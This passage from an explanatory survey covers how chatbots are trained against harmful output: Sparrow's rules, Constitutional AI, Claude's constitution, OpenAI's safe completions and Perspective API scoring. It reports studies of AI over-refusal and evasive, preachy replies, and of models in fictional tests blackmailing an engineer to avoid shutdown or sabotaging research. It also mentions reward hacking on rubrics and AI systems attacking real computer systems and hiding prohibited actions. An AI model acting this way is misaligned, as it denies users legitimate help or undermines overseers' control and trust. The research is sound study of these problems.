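- Seven on misinformation, which cover medical, legal and financial advice, conspiracy theories, implausible claims, assumptions about the user, and claims to have done something in the real world.
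- One general rule against harmful statements.
- Four on being helpful, such as staying on topic and not repeating itself.

The prompted Chinchilla model rarely wrote anything harmful unless a user provoked it, so the researchers could not base the rules only on the failures they saw. They took most of the harm rules from published research on harmful language and consulted a lawyer about the rules on giving advice. They kept every rule short and self-contained because a rater often saw only one.

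### Trying to break one rule

In the adversarial task, a rater saw a single rule and tried to get Sparrow to break it. The same rater then judged whether Sparrow had broken the rule, using a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". Glaese and colleagues collected 14,576 of these conversations.

Sparrow's developers ran an experiment with 1,078 conversations to find out whether separate rules were worth the effort. In half of the conversations, raters targeted a specific rule. In the other half, they targeted the general rule against harm, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other raters then judged the conversations against all the rules.

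Raters who had a specific rule to attack were better at getting the chatbot to break it. The difference was especially large for rules that people seldom think of, such as the one on financial advice, even though everyone saw that rule on the list. Judges also agreed more on whether a conversation broke any specific rule (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it was harmful in general (0.37).

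A classifier that received each rule as text also did better than a general safety classifier trained on the same conversations. It had a 0.85 chance of ranking a random violation above a random harmless conversation, compared with 0.77 for the general classifier, and still reached 0.81 with half the training data. The test set had only about 160 conversations, and the advantage may not come entirely from the separate rules because the two classifiers also differed in design. Still, needing less training data would be valuable because somebody has to read every additional example of abuse.

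The general rule still helped find harms the list had missed. At least 19 of the 566 conversations that targeted the rule revealed new kinds of harm.

### Two reward models and a loss

DeepMind used the judgements to train two kinds of reward model, both based on Chinchilla. One kind, the rule model, receives a conversation and the text of one rule, and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke it. Llama Guard later used a list of categories in a similar way. Because the rule comes at the end of the input, the model can process the conversation once and reuse the result for all the rules.

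The preference model estimates which reply people would choose. Its training data consists of about 73,000 comparisons, a third of them from an earlier DeepMind project, in which a rater saw several replies to the same conversation and picked the best. The model gives each reply a score r, and training reduces the loss

−log(exp(r_b) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ))

where b is the reply the rater chose and the sum covers every reply in the comparison. The fraction is the model's estimate of the probability that the rater would choose b, so the loss is small when the model expected the choice and large when it did not.

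Suppose a rater preferred reply B to reply A. Glaese and colleagues added to each comparison a distractor, a reply from an unrelated conversation, so that the model would also learn to penalise answers that are off topic. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Reply | Score r | exp(r) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| B (chosen) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Distractor | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

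The loss is −log 0.24, or about 1.41. If training swaps the scores of A and B, the probability of B rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to all three would leave them unchanged. Another term in the loss therefore keeps the scores close to zero. With two replies, the formula becomes −log σ(r_b − r_other), the same form as the DPO loss. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparison, without a separate reward model.

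### Reranking and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use these models is reranking, which resembles LaMDA's method. Sparrow writes eight candidate replies, four from its own knowledge and four based on search results, and the system sends the one with the highest score:

score = [e^P / (e^P + e^A)] × (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n)

P is the reply's preference score, A is the average preference score, and each R is the probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. LaMDA drops any candidate below its safety threshold, but this formula lets a high preference score make up for some risk of breaking a rule. A reply with an average preference score that is certain to follow all 23 rules scores 0.5. A reply one point above average with a 10% chance of breaking one rule scores 0.73 × 0.90 = 0.66, so it ranks higher.

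Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, so that it more often gives replies that the reward models score highly. The reward is the preference score plus the average of the rule scores, minus penalties for length and bad formatting. Another penalty keeps Sparrow close to the model it started from, because otherwise it could end up repeating a single high-scoring reply.

The conversations for this training came from a set of real questions, the raters, and hostile questions generated by Chinchilla. Sparrow also continued its own earlier conversations, playing both sides for up to 12 messages. Sparrow uses both reinforcement learning and reranking. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation during training but adds none when the chatbot is used, whereas reranking requires eight drafts for every message.

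### Results under attack

Raters got Sparrow to break the rule they were targeting in 8% of conversations, far less often than the prompted baseline, which is Chinchilla given a written example of good behaviour and no further training. This test was harder than the one Xu and colleagues used in 2020, because people attacked the finished system instead of an earlier one. The 8% can't be compared with LaMDA's 4.8%, which is a share of single replies under different rules. The person who judged each conversation was the one trying to break the rule, so some labels may be too harsh, as in 2020.

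The average also includes five rules on which Sparrow did not improve: those on stereotypes, subtle slights, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. Search results often contained a convincing answer to a medical question, or a stereotype that Sparrow could repeat. When a user asked how to sue someone for a slap, Sparrow found a legal website and explained that the user could sue for battery. Many of the people who chose between replies had also never seen the rules, so they may have picked replies that broke them.

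The third reason is a shortage of data. To protect the raters, the researchers limited how much abuse they collected, so they had 4,302 ratings for the rule on feelings and opinions but only 562 for the rule on insults. The limit seems to have worked, since raters reported in only 12 of 533 surveys that the adversarial task affected their well-being more than similar work without harmful language. But it left the rule model with the least training data on some of the most offensive replies.

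Raters liked the model's replies more with reranking, whether the model had been prompted, fine-tuned on good replies or trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both made the model break rules less often. Combining reinforcement learning with reranking gave the best results on both measures.

The results also depend on what the reward measures. When the researchers trained Chinchilla for preference alone, raters liked its replies much more, but it broke the rules more often. Adding either hostile conversations or the rule scores to the training reduced the violations, and adding both reduced them most. Raters still clearly preferred the model trained with both to the prompted baseline.

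The table shows how each step affected factual answers, measured by how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported by the excerpt that came with it.

| Training | Little or no reranking | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 70% | 71% |
| Fine-tuning on good replies | 57% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning | 68% | 78% |

The margins of error were 4 to 7 points, so reranking clearly helped both trained models, but the difference between them with eight candidates could be due to chance. In other comparisons, raters preferred Sparrow's answers to those of GopherCite, DeepMind's earlier question-answering system, 63% of the time. They rated Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy after 69% of conversations, compared with 54% for the prompted baseline without search.

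### Bias that no single reply reveals

A rule can only forbid something that a rater can recognise in one conversation. Sparrow's rule on stereotypes forbids the chatbot from claiming that women make bad scientists. But if the chatbot tends to leave women out when users ask about notable scientists, no single answer breaks the rule.

Glaese and colleagues looked for such patterns with questions that a model can answer in line with a stereotype or against it. Their bias score is

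s = 2 × (answers in line with the stereotype / all answers that take a side) − 1

so 0 means an even balance and 1 means that the model always follows the stereotype. On Winogender, which tests whether a model links occupations to a gender, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10.

The increase was larger on a second test, BBQ, for questions that don't contain enough information to answer. The right reply to these is "I don't know", and the researchers multiplied s by the share of questions on which the model guessed instead. The result rose from 0.05 to 0.10 on average and in 10 of 11 categories, including age, disability and physical appearance.

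Most of the rise in bias seems to come from more guessing. The prompted baseline correctly declined to answer 87% of these questions and the trained model only 65%, so the rate of guessing rose from 13% to 35%. Dividing the bias scores by those rates gives an s of roughly 0.38 before training and 0.29 after it, so the guesses leaned no further towards stereotypes than before. The increase in guessing fits the way Sparrow learned, since raters choosing the better of several replies will often pick one that answers the question.

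### Who wrote the rules and who judged

Both research teams describe their rules as a starting point. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote LaMDA's objectives for American society and doubt that any single set could suit cultures whose norms conflict. DeepMind (2022) called Sparrow's rules "preliminary" and wanted contributions from outside experts, users and the groups most affected. Geoffrey Irving, who helped lead the project, said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, "It can't just be DeepMind researchers deciding what the rules are". Sparrow's method works for any rules, and Glaese and colleagues warn that someone could use it just as easily to enforce harmful ones.

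The raters were not typical users either. LaMDA's raters were all in the United States, and people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. Sparrow's raters were native English speakers in the United Kingdom with university degrees, and 81% were white. When Sparrow's raters chose among three replies, they agreed on the best one 67% of the time. Neither project studied in depth whether disagreements were related to the raters' social or cultural backgrounds.

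Raters can also miss problems. A user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend who was kind and caring, like Sparrow. It answered that it couldn't feel love and was "clearly not a male". One researcher thought the reply assumed that the user was a woman, but agreed that it didn't when a second pointed this out. A third then noticed that the reply could suggest that Sparrow was female, when it should have no gender. Since the people who worked on the rules needed three attempts, a rater working alone will probably overlook such cases. Agreement was low on the rule against subtle slights, and the researchers suggest that discussion, perhaps with a chatbot pointing out problems, could help raters judge more accurately.

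More detailed rules would make each judgement easier but the whole task longer. The researchers never asked anyone to consider more than five rules at once, and they expected a system with hundreds or thousands of rules to need a different design.

### From rules to rubrics

Developers have since got around part of this limit by having language models do the judging, and by writing criteria for each request instead of one list for every conversation. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines such a rubric as a set of criteria for a particular prompt x:

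R(x) = {c₁, c₂, …, c_K}

One criterion might concern correctness and another safety. As with Sparrow's rules, the separate judgements then combine into a reward.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training on checklists of this kind clearly outperformed training on a single overall rating. This agrees with Sparrow's result for specific rules, although in the 2025 work the judge was a language model and the aim was better answers in general. *Rubrics as Rewards* also proposes learning a separate weight for each criterion, or changing the weights during training. Sparrow's reward weighted every rule equally, so a threat counted the same as an unwarranted assumption about the user.

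*RUBAS* (2026) extends the idea to the safety of agents, which can do harm through the tools they use as well as through what they write. One alternative to rubrics that it tests is a fixed formula. For a harmless request, the agent earns a reward only if it uses a tool. For a sensitive one, every tool it uses must also be on a safe list, and for a harmful one it must refuse and use no tools. Other alternatives include a reward from Qwen3Guard and training with DPO. A rubric can cover things the formula leaves out, such as how well the agent explains a refusal.

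A chatbot can also learn to satisfy the criteria without giving a better answer, a problem known as reward hacking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tries to reduce it in medical question answering by changing how the rubrics are designed. The survey also finds that ambiguity and the level of detail in the criteria affect how well the training works. A language model can apply hundreds of rules, but a person or another model still has to write them clearly.

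## Constitutional AI and safe completions

LaMDA and Sparrow were trained on the judgments of people who checked thousands of replies against written rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given much of that work to language models, which apply principles that people write. Both companies also wanted to stop safety training from making chatbots dodge questions they could safely answer. The earlier BlenderBot turned users down by changing the subject, which kept the conversation going but didn't help someone with a serious question.

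### A model that rewrites its own replies

Before releasing its chatbot Claude, Anthropic used human feedback to train an assistant that often refused to discuss controversial subjects. After a single objectionable question, it could give canned answers for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had rewarded such answers because they were harmless. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, without using any human labels of harm.

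They started from an assistant that had learned only to be helpful, and would therefore help with almost anything. For the first stage of training they wrote 16 principles, each made up of an instruction to criticise a reply and an instruction to rewrite it. The stage works as follows:

1. The helpful assistant answers a message designed to draw out something harmful.
2. A program picks one of the 16 principles at random and asks the assistant to criticise its own answer accordingly.
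3. The assistant rewrites the answer in the light of the criticism.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with a new random principle each time, until there are four revisions.
5. A pretrained model, which has had no safety training, learns from all the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers that preserve its usefulness.

In one example, the user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the assistant gave practical tips. In its first criticism, the assistant said the answer helped someone commit a crime. In its first revision, it advised against stealing and suggested food banks and assistance programmes for anyone who couldn't afford groceries.

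The later rounds added little. The second criticism described the new answer as perfect, and the second revision barely changed it. The third criticism was that the answer needed stronger discouragement, so the assistant added a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing suggested that the user was a child. One of the 16 principles concerns children, and the program had probably picked it. In the last revision, the assistant wrote that stealing is wrong and can hurt people, and kept the advice about food banks.

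Bai and colleagues found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and that the model's criticisms of its answers were often inaccurate or overstated. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, revised its answers almost as well without criticising them first, but the researchers kept this step because it offered some view of the model's reasoning. The number of principles didn't affect how harmless the revisions were, though the researchers expected a longer list to produce more varied replies.

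The method needs far less human work than Sparrow's. Crowdworkers had already written 42,496 of the hostile messages for an earlier project, and a language model generated another 140,335. With four revisions of each answer, that gives about 730,000 training examples, and nobody had to label them for harm.

### A model that compares replies

The first stage made the model less harmful than the helpful assistant it learned from, but more harmful than an assistant trained on human labels of harm. The second stage used reinforcement learning, as Sparrow did, but a model compared the responses for harm instead of people.

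For each hostile message, the model from the first stage generates two replies, A and B. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, both replies and a principle from a second list of 16. One principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the answers "A" and "B" become the label.

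If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.30 and "B" 0.10, with the rest spread over other tokens, dividing each by their sum gives labels of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. A person's vote for A would instead give labels of 1 and 0. A reward model then learns to predict these labels, much as Sparrow's preference model does, and its scores guide the reinforcement learning.

These graded labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues think this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that choices made with 75% confidence were right about 75% of the time.

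The researchers also had the feedback model write out its reasoning before it chose between replies. This made it better at picking the less harmful one, but its labels became probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the chatbot trained on them gave extreme replies. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, so that a label could favor a reply only slightly, gave the best results.

People still judged helpfulness. The reward model's training data combined 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness with 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness from the feedback model.

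### Harmless without being evasive

To compare the assistants, crowdworkers conversed with two models at a time and chose between their replies at each step. Bai and colleagues converted these choices into Elo scores, which are used in chess to rate players by their results against each other. The assistant trained in both stages was significantly more harmless than those trained on human feedback, including the one trained on human labels of harm. It was also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. The version whose feedback model reasoned first was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version without reasoning.

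The Constitutional AI result shows that a short list of principles can replace a large set of human labels and change the standard for judging replies at the same time. It doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people do, because the test put the assistant trained on human labels at a disadvantage. Crowdworkers in the test were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, but the human labels came from an earlier period without that instruction, when workers had often rewarded evasion. Collecting new human labels under the new instructions would have made the comparison fairer.

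The samples show the difference in evasiveness. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the assistant trained on human labels replied, "Sorry, I'm unable to provide responses to this". The constitutional assistant recommended any career she was passionate about and listed fields from engineering to law. When asked how to get rid of homeless people, a question also put to LaMDA, the assistant trained on human labels again declined to respond. The constitutional assistant objected to the wording and then discussed affordable housing, shelters and mental health treatment.

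Bai and colleagues describe the new assistant as "virtually never evasive". In a footnote citing the 2020 work by Xu and colleagues, they acknowledge that evasion can be a virtue in some contexts, but they regard it as a fault in an assistant. The two groups probably disagree because their systems had different purposes. BlenderBot made small talk, where little is lost by changing the subject.

Too much of this training made the assistant harsh with users or led it to add the same reassuring phrases to most of its answers. When someone asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea firmly and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Asked whether Asians can be trusted, another version recommended therapy. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage replies that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". The replies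 seemed to improve, although the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

### From 16 principles to 20,000 words

Anthropic's present constitution looks very different. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour in about 20,000 words. It is used directly in training, in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* with the constitution's lead author, Amanda Askell (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026).

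The 2022 principles gave instructions without explaining them. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the new document as giving "a thorough explanation of our intentions and the reasons behind them". *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes the change as teaching the chatbot how to think as well as what to do.

Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution for Claude itself to read. On its *Claude's Constitution* page, the company calls the text the "final authority" on its vision for the model and says all other guidance and training should agree with it. The constitution applies to the Claude models on general release, but Anthropic says some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. The company also warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document.

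### Which training carries over

The case for explaining reasons rests partly on experiments about generalisation, meaning whether training in one kind of situation improves behaviour in another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In these tests, the model acts as an agent with a strong goal and has an opportunity to achieve it unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down, sabotaging someone's research or framing someone for a crime.

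The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it took the unethical option, averaged over three situations.

| Additional training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI resists a similar temptation | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The AI resists and explains its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
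| The AI resists and explains its values | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The AI behaved correctly in all the examples of temptation. Showing this behaviour alone helped little, even though the situations closely resembled the tests. Adding the AI's reasons helped far more. The advice examples worked just as well with about 1/28 of the text, even though in them the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

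Much of the advice examples' effect came from a step similar to the revisions of 2022. After drafting its advice, Claude reread the conversation with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to follow it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

Scores on the tests could also be misleading, because training on similar temptations improved them without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on temptations like those in the tests. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

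The researchers also tried teaching the constitution through text that resembled ordinary pretraining data. They had language models write documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well, none specifically about blackmail. Training on a large collection of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, which used smaller models, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted after reinforcement learning.

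Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model without relevant safety training behaves like the AIs described in its pretraining data, including the villains of science fiction. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, gave a less encouraging assessment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also noted that Claude and other AI systems had by then attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions.

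The two accounts are compatible. In the May experiments, which used older models, some training carried over to three situations and a set of audits, but other training didn't. Kutasov and colleagues warned that their tests couldn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey's remark describes broader experience with newer models. Together, the accounts suggest that explaining principles works better than showing correct behaviour, but that a developer can't assume the training will carry over beyond the situations tested.

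Neither account is about insults or hateful remarks, so applying this to toxic conversation requires some inference. But BlenderBot's baked-in safety had the same weakness. It worked much better on conversation openings taken from Reddit than when people deliberately tried to provoke unsafe replies.

### Judging the reply instead of the request

OpenAI took a different approach to the problem of evasive replies. Its earlier safety training taught a model to answer acceptable requests in full and refuse the rest. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this training makes the model depend too much on how a request is worded.

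In one example, a user asks what current, battery and wiring are needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The user could be planning a firework display or building a bomb. OpenAI's o3 model gave complete instructions when the request was phrased like an engineering problem, but refused outright when the user sought the same information by asking how to light the charge.

With safe completions, the deciding factor is the content of the reply. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, withheld the specifications even from the user with the engineering problem. It explained why, referred to the relevant safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

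The training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a request with OpenAI's written policy for that kind of content, reasons about the policy and writes a reply. The reasoning and reply become a training example, but the policy is left out of the input, so the model being trained has to learn to apply it from memory. That model learns to choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning refines its choices.

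OpenAI had to rewrite its policy as well. Under the old version, the model was supposed to refuse anything that too closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. The new test is whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may therefore describe in general terms how car thieves work, but may not give instructions. It should still refuse to give otherwise allowed information if the user states a harmful purpose, such as wanting to blow up a building.

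### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

During reinforcement learning, two reward models score each reply. The safety score s is 1 for a reply that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a borderline or minor one. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative. The reward is the product:

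r = h × s

With invented scores for the question about the pyrotechnic charge, the calculation looks like this:

| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a reason and safe alternatives | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Partial answer with general principles only | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Fuller answer with a minor violation | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
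| Complete instructions | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The bare refusal gets almost no reward, so training encourages the model to find something it can safely offer. The complete instructions get no reward, however helpful they are. Adding the scores would not have this effect, because the instructions would get 1.00, close to the bare refusal's 1.10.

In the fourth row, a fuller answer with a small violation outscores a partial answer that breaks no rule, even though Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. Sparrow's reranking formula had the same weakness. Whether it matters in practice depends on how sharply the safety score falls for small violations.

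### GPT-5 against o3

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and kept everything else the same. They also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5. That comparison is closer to what users experience, but GPT-5 is a newer and more capable model, so safe completions can't explain all of its results.

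The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, more than half of them about illegal or harmful acts. Each model answered every request four times. A reasoning model then sorted the requests into benign, malicious and dual-use (those whose purpose was unclear), and graded the replies. It rated only the safe replies for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4.

In the controlled experiment, safe completions made replies to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same for benign and malicious requests, though it fell slightly for malicious requests about illegal acts. Helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use requests and by more than a point for malicious ones. GPT-5 was more helpful than o3 and safer for all three kinds of request, by 9 percentage points for dual-use requests and 10 for malicious ones.

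The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests partly reflects the grading scale. A flat refusal gets 1 point, safety advice gets 2 and a useful alternative gets 3, so a model that learns to explain its refusals will score higher almost automatically.

Human reviewers provide a more independent check. For 2,000 requests about illegal behaviour, between three and five people rated the safety of each reply and chose the more helpful of two, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written which reply. (The helpfulness figures leave out ties.)

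| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The remaining unsafe replies were also less serious. Reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer replies from the safe-completion model than from the refusal model, and to half as many from GPT-5 as from o3. This is probably because a refusal-trained model that misjudges a request answers it completely, while a model trained on safe completions tends to leave out the most dangerous details even when it says too much.

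The difference was particularly large in biology, where Yuan and colleagues used 620 requests that were related to biological weapons or only appeared to be. An automatic grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled experiment, safe completions were as safe as refusals on these requests and about half a point more helpful.

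### Measuring over-refusal

The usual measure of over-refusal is simple:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests

The requests are hard to choose because almost any chatbot will answer a question about pasta. Researchers need harmless questions that look dangerous, such as the one about killing a mosquito that the guard models misjudged. Yuan and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bang An and colleagues, who generated such questions automatically. Harder sets of questions produce higher refusal rates, so figures from different tests aren't comparable.

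Current models still often refuse harmless requests in tests. Reflection AI's Beam failed to comply with 18.5% of harmless requests in the company's own evaluation, and the small chatbot that the Qwen team rewarded only for safety refused far more.

Even a low rate of refusing harmless requests affects many people, because most requests are harmless. In a hypothetical example, 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and a chatbot refuses 9 of them along with 5% of the 990 harmless ones. It refuses about 50 harmless requests, so roughly 85% of its refusals are mistakes.

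Safe completions make over-refusal harder to count. GPT-5's reply about the pyrotechnic charge is a partial refusal, which a count of flat refusals would miss, even though a professional who needed the figures would have to look elsewhere. The four-point scale captures partial refusals better because only a full answer gets 4 points, and scores on benign requests did improve slightly. Yuan and colleagues included harmless biology questions to test for over-refusal, but their main results average the helpfulness scores for harmless and dangerous questions together.

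### When a model is the judge

One objection to both methods is that they can train a model on another model's mistakes as a judge, and there is good evidence that this happens. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's existing reward model to select examples of resisting temptation, the results were worse than when they used a language model with specific instructions. They think the reward model was a poor measure of good behaviour in that setting. The preachy replies of 2022 arose in a similar way, as training pushed the chatbot further and further towards what the reward model scored highly.

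Human judges also have faults. The evasive assistant learned from people, and some of Sparrow's raters may have favoured replies that broke its rules. Changing a principle is also easier than collecting new labels, so a developer can correct faults in a model's judgements sooner. Bai and colleagues tested whether models could pick the better of two replies in 438 conversations. Larger models did better, and the trend suggested that models beyond 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on human feedback.

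The best safeguard is probably to have models do the routine judging and people independently check the results, as OpenAI did with its 2,000 requests. The human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader, so it is unlikely that safe completions score well merely because they suit that grader, at least on requests about illegal acts.

Bai and colleagues also warn that if training needs less human feedback, developers may release models that nobody has observed closely. They point out a benefit for workers too, since fewer of them would have to spend their days provoking a chatbot into saying something vile.

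### Principles chosen by companies

Both methods also give a few employees great influence over what millions of people hear from a chatbot. The 16 principles for comparing replies contained some debatable choices. In one, the model has to consider what a person like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say, and in another it has to choose the reply "least likely to offend a socially-aware audience". OpenAI's judgement about how much detail makes a crime materially easier is similarly debatable.

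Bai and colleagues reply that any developer has to choose some principles, even if they remain hidden in the training data. Putting them in a page of instructions lets anyone read principles that nobody could work out from tens of thousands of labels. This answers the criticism about secrecy better than the criticism that companies have too much power. The researchers described their list as fairly ad hoc and wanted a wider group of people to develop future ones, adapted to where a model would be used.

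Anthropic has partly done this. Askell and colleagues thank external reviewers for their contributions and list several Claude models as co-authors, but the company still has the final say. Publishing the text has at least made outside scrutiny possible. In *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, an article in the conservative American outlet the Washington Free Beacon, Sibarium (2026) examined the ethicists who shape Claude's values. Readers who object to the ethicists' views can now point to the text the ethicists helped to produce, but these readers have no vote on the next version.

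## Perspective API and the measurement of toxicity

Much of the evidence on toxic language models depends on one company's definition of toxicity. Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, supplied the scores for RealToxicityPrompts, for the web pages that Longpre and colleagues filtered, and for the models trained on 4chan posts. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another one. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

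### What the score means

Perspective scores a short text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and separately for qualities such as insult, threat and profanity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". It trained its models on human-labelled comments from online discussions. The version for 18 languages was trained on 38 million records.

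*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the labelling instructions did not match Perspective's definition of toxicity. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive others away, but labellers could mark a comment as toxic for either reason. The link between toxicity and leaving is also doubtful. The paper cites a 2025 experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there.

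The score expresses how certain the model is, not how bad the text is. As Welbl, Glaese and colleagues explain in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a text that scores 0.7 isn't necessarily worse than one that scores 0.5. The number is also hard to read as a probability, because Jigsaw scaled it on a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. Suppose a score s were exactly right on that dataset. In a collection where a share b of the texts is toxic, the chance that a text with this score is toxic would be

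P(toxic) = s·b / (s·b + (1 − s)(1 − b))

If half of a chatbot's replies are toxic (b = 0.5), the probability that a reply is toxic equals its score, s. If only 5% are toxic, a reply that scores 0.7 has about an 11% chance of being toxic. Studies based on RealToxicityPrompts count every text that scores above 0.5 as toxic, however rarely the model produces toxic text.

Perspective also scores each text without the surrounding conversation, so it can't detect BlenderBot's tendency to agree with hateful remarks. It scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation doesn't mention, and many chatbot replies are longer.

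Si, Backes and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, compared Perspective's labels for open-domain chatbots' replies with the majority vote of three of the researchers. Perspective flagged 64% of the toxic replies, and 53% of the replies it flagged were toxic. They still considered it accurate enough for their study, and it may well be accurate enough for comparing chatbots that differ a lot in toxicity.

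### 241 papers and a circular test

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 use it as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter pretraining data, while 18 are critiques of the service. One researcher sorted the papers by hand. A language model used to check the sorting chose the same category 80.3% of the time, so the category counts are less certain than the total.

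Hartmann and colleagues worry most about papers that use Perspective for both filtering and evaluation, because the same errors can affect both steps. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless text about gay people, a filter removes that text from the training data. The resulting model writes less of it and therefore gets a better Perspective score, which doesn't reveal the mistake.

Xu and colleagues avoided a similar problem in 2020 by having human judges, not a classifier, grade their two-stage systems. Most later work on detoxifying language models included no human evaluation, or only a small one.

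### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, but it did not announce every change or give users a version number to cite. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of this retraining by rescoring old texts with the service.

In February 2023 they rescored the 2020 dataset RealToxicityPrompts. The number of toxic openings had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%, which doesn't match its counts). About 10,000 openings had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 from non-toxic to toxic. Of the 25,000 full sentences that Gehman and colleagues had chosen with scores of 0.75 or more, only 5,228 still scored that high.

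Rescoring also changed the rankings on HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University that listed 37 models by the share of their continuations that Perspective rated toxic. HELM was only about six months old, but rescoring its stored continuations changed the results of 13 models and the ranks of 24. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

Comparing scores from different versions of Perspective can also make a new method look better than it is. UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, had been compared with figures copied from the 2021 DExperts paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA's average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it looked more toxic relative to the older methods than it had originally. This would be expected if the copied figures came from an earlier, stricter version of Perspective.

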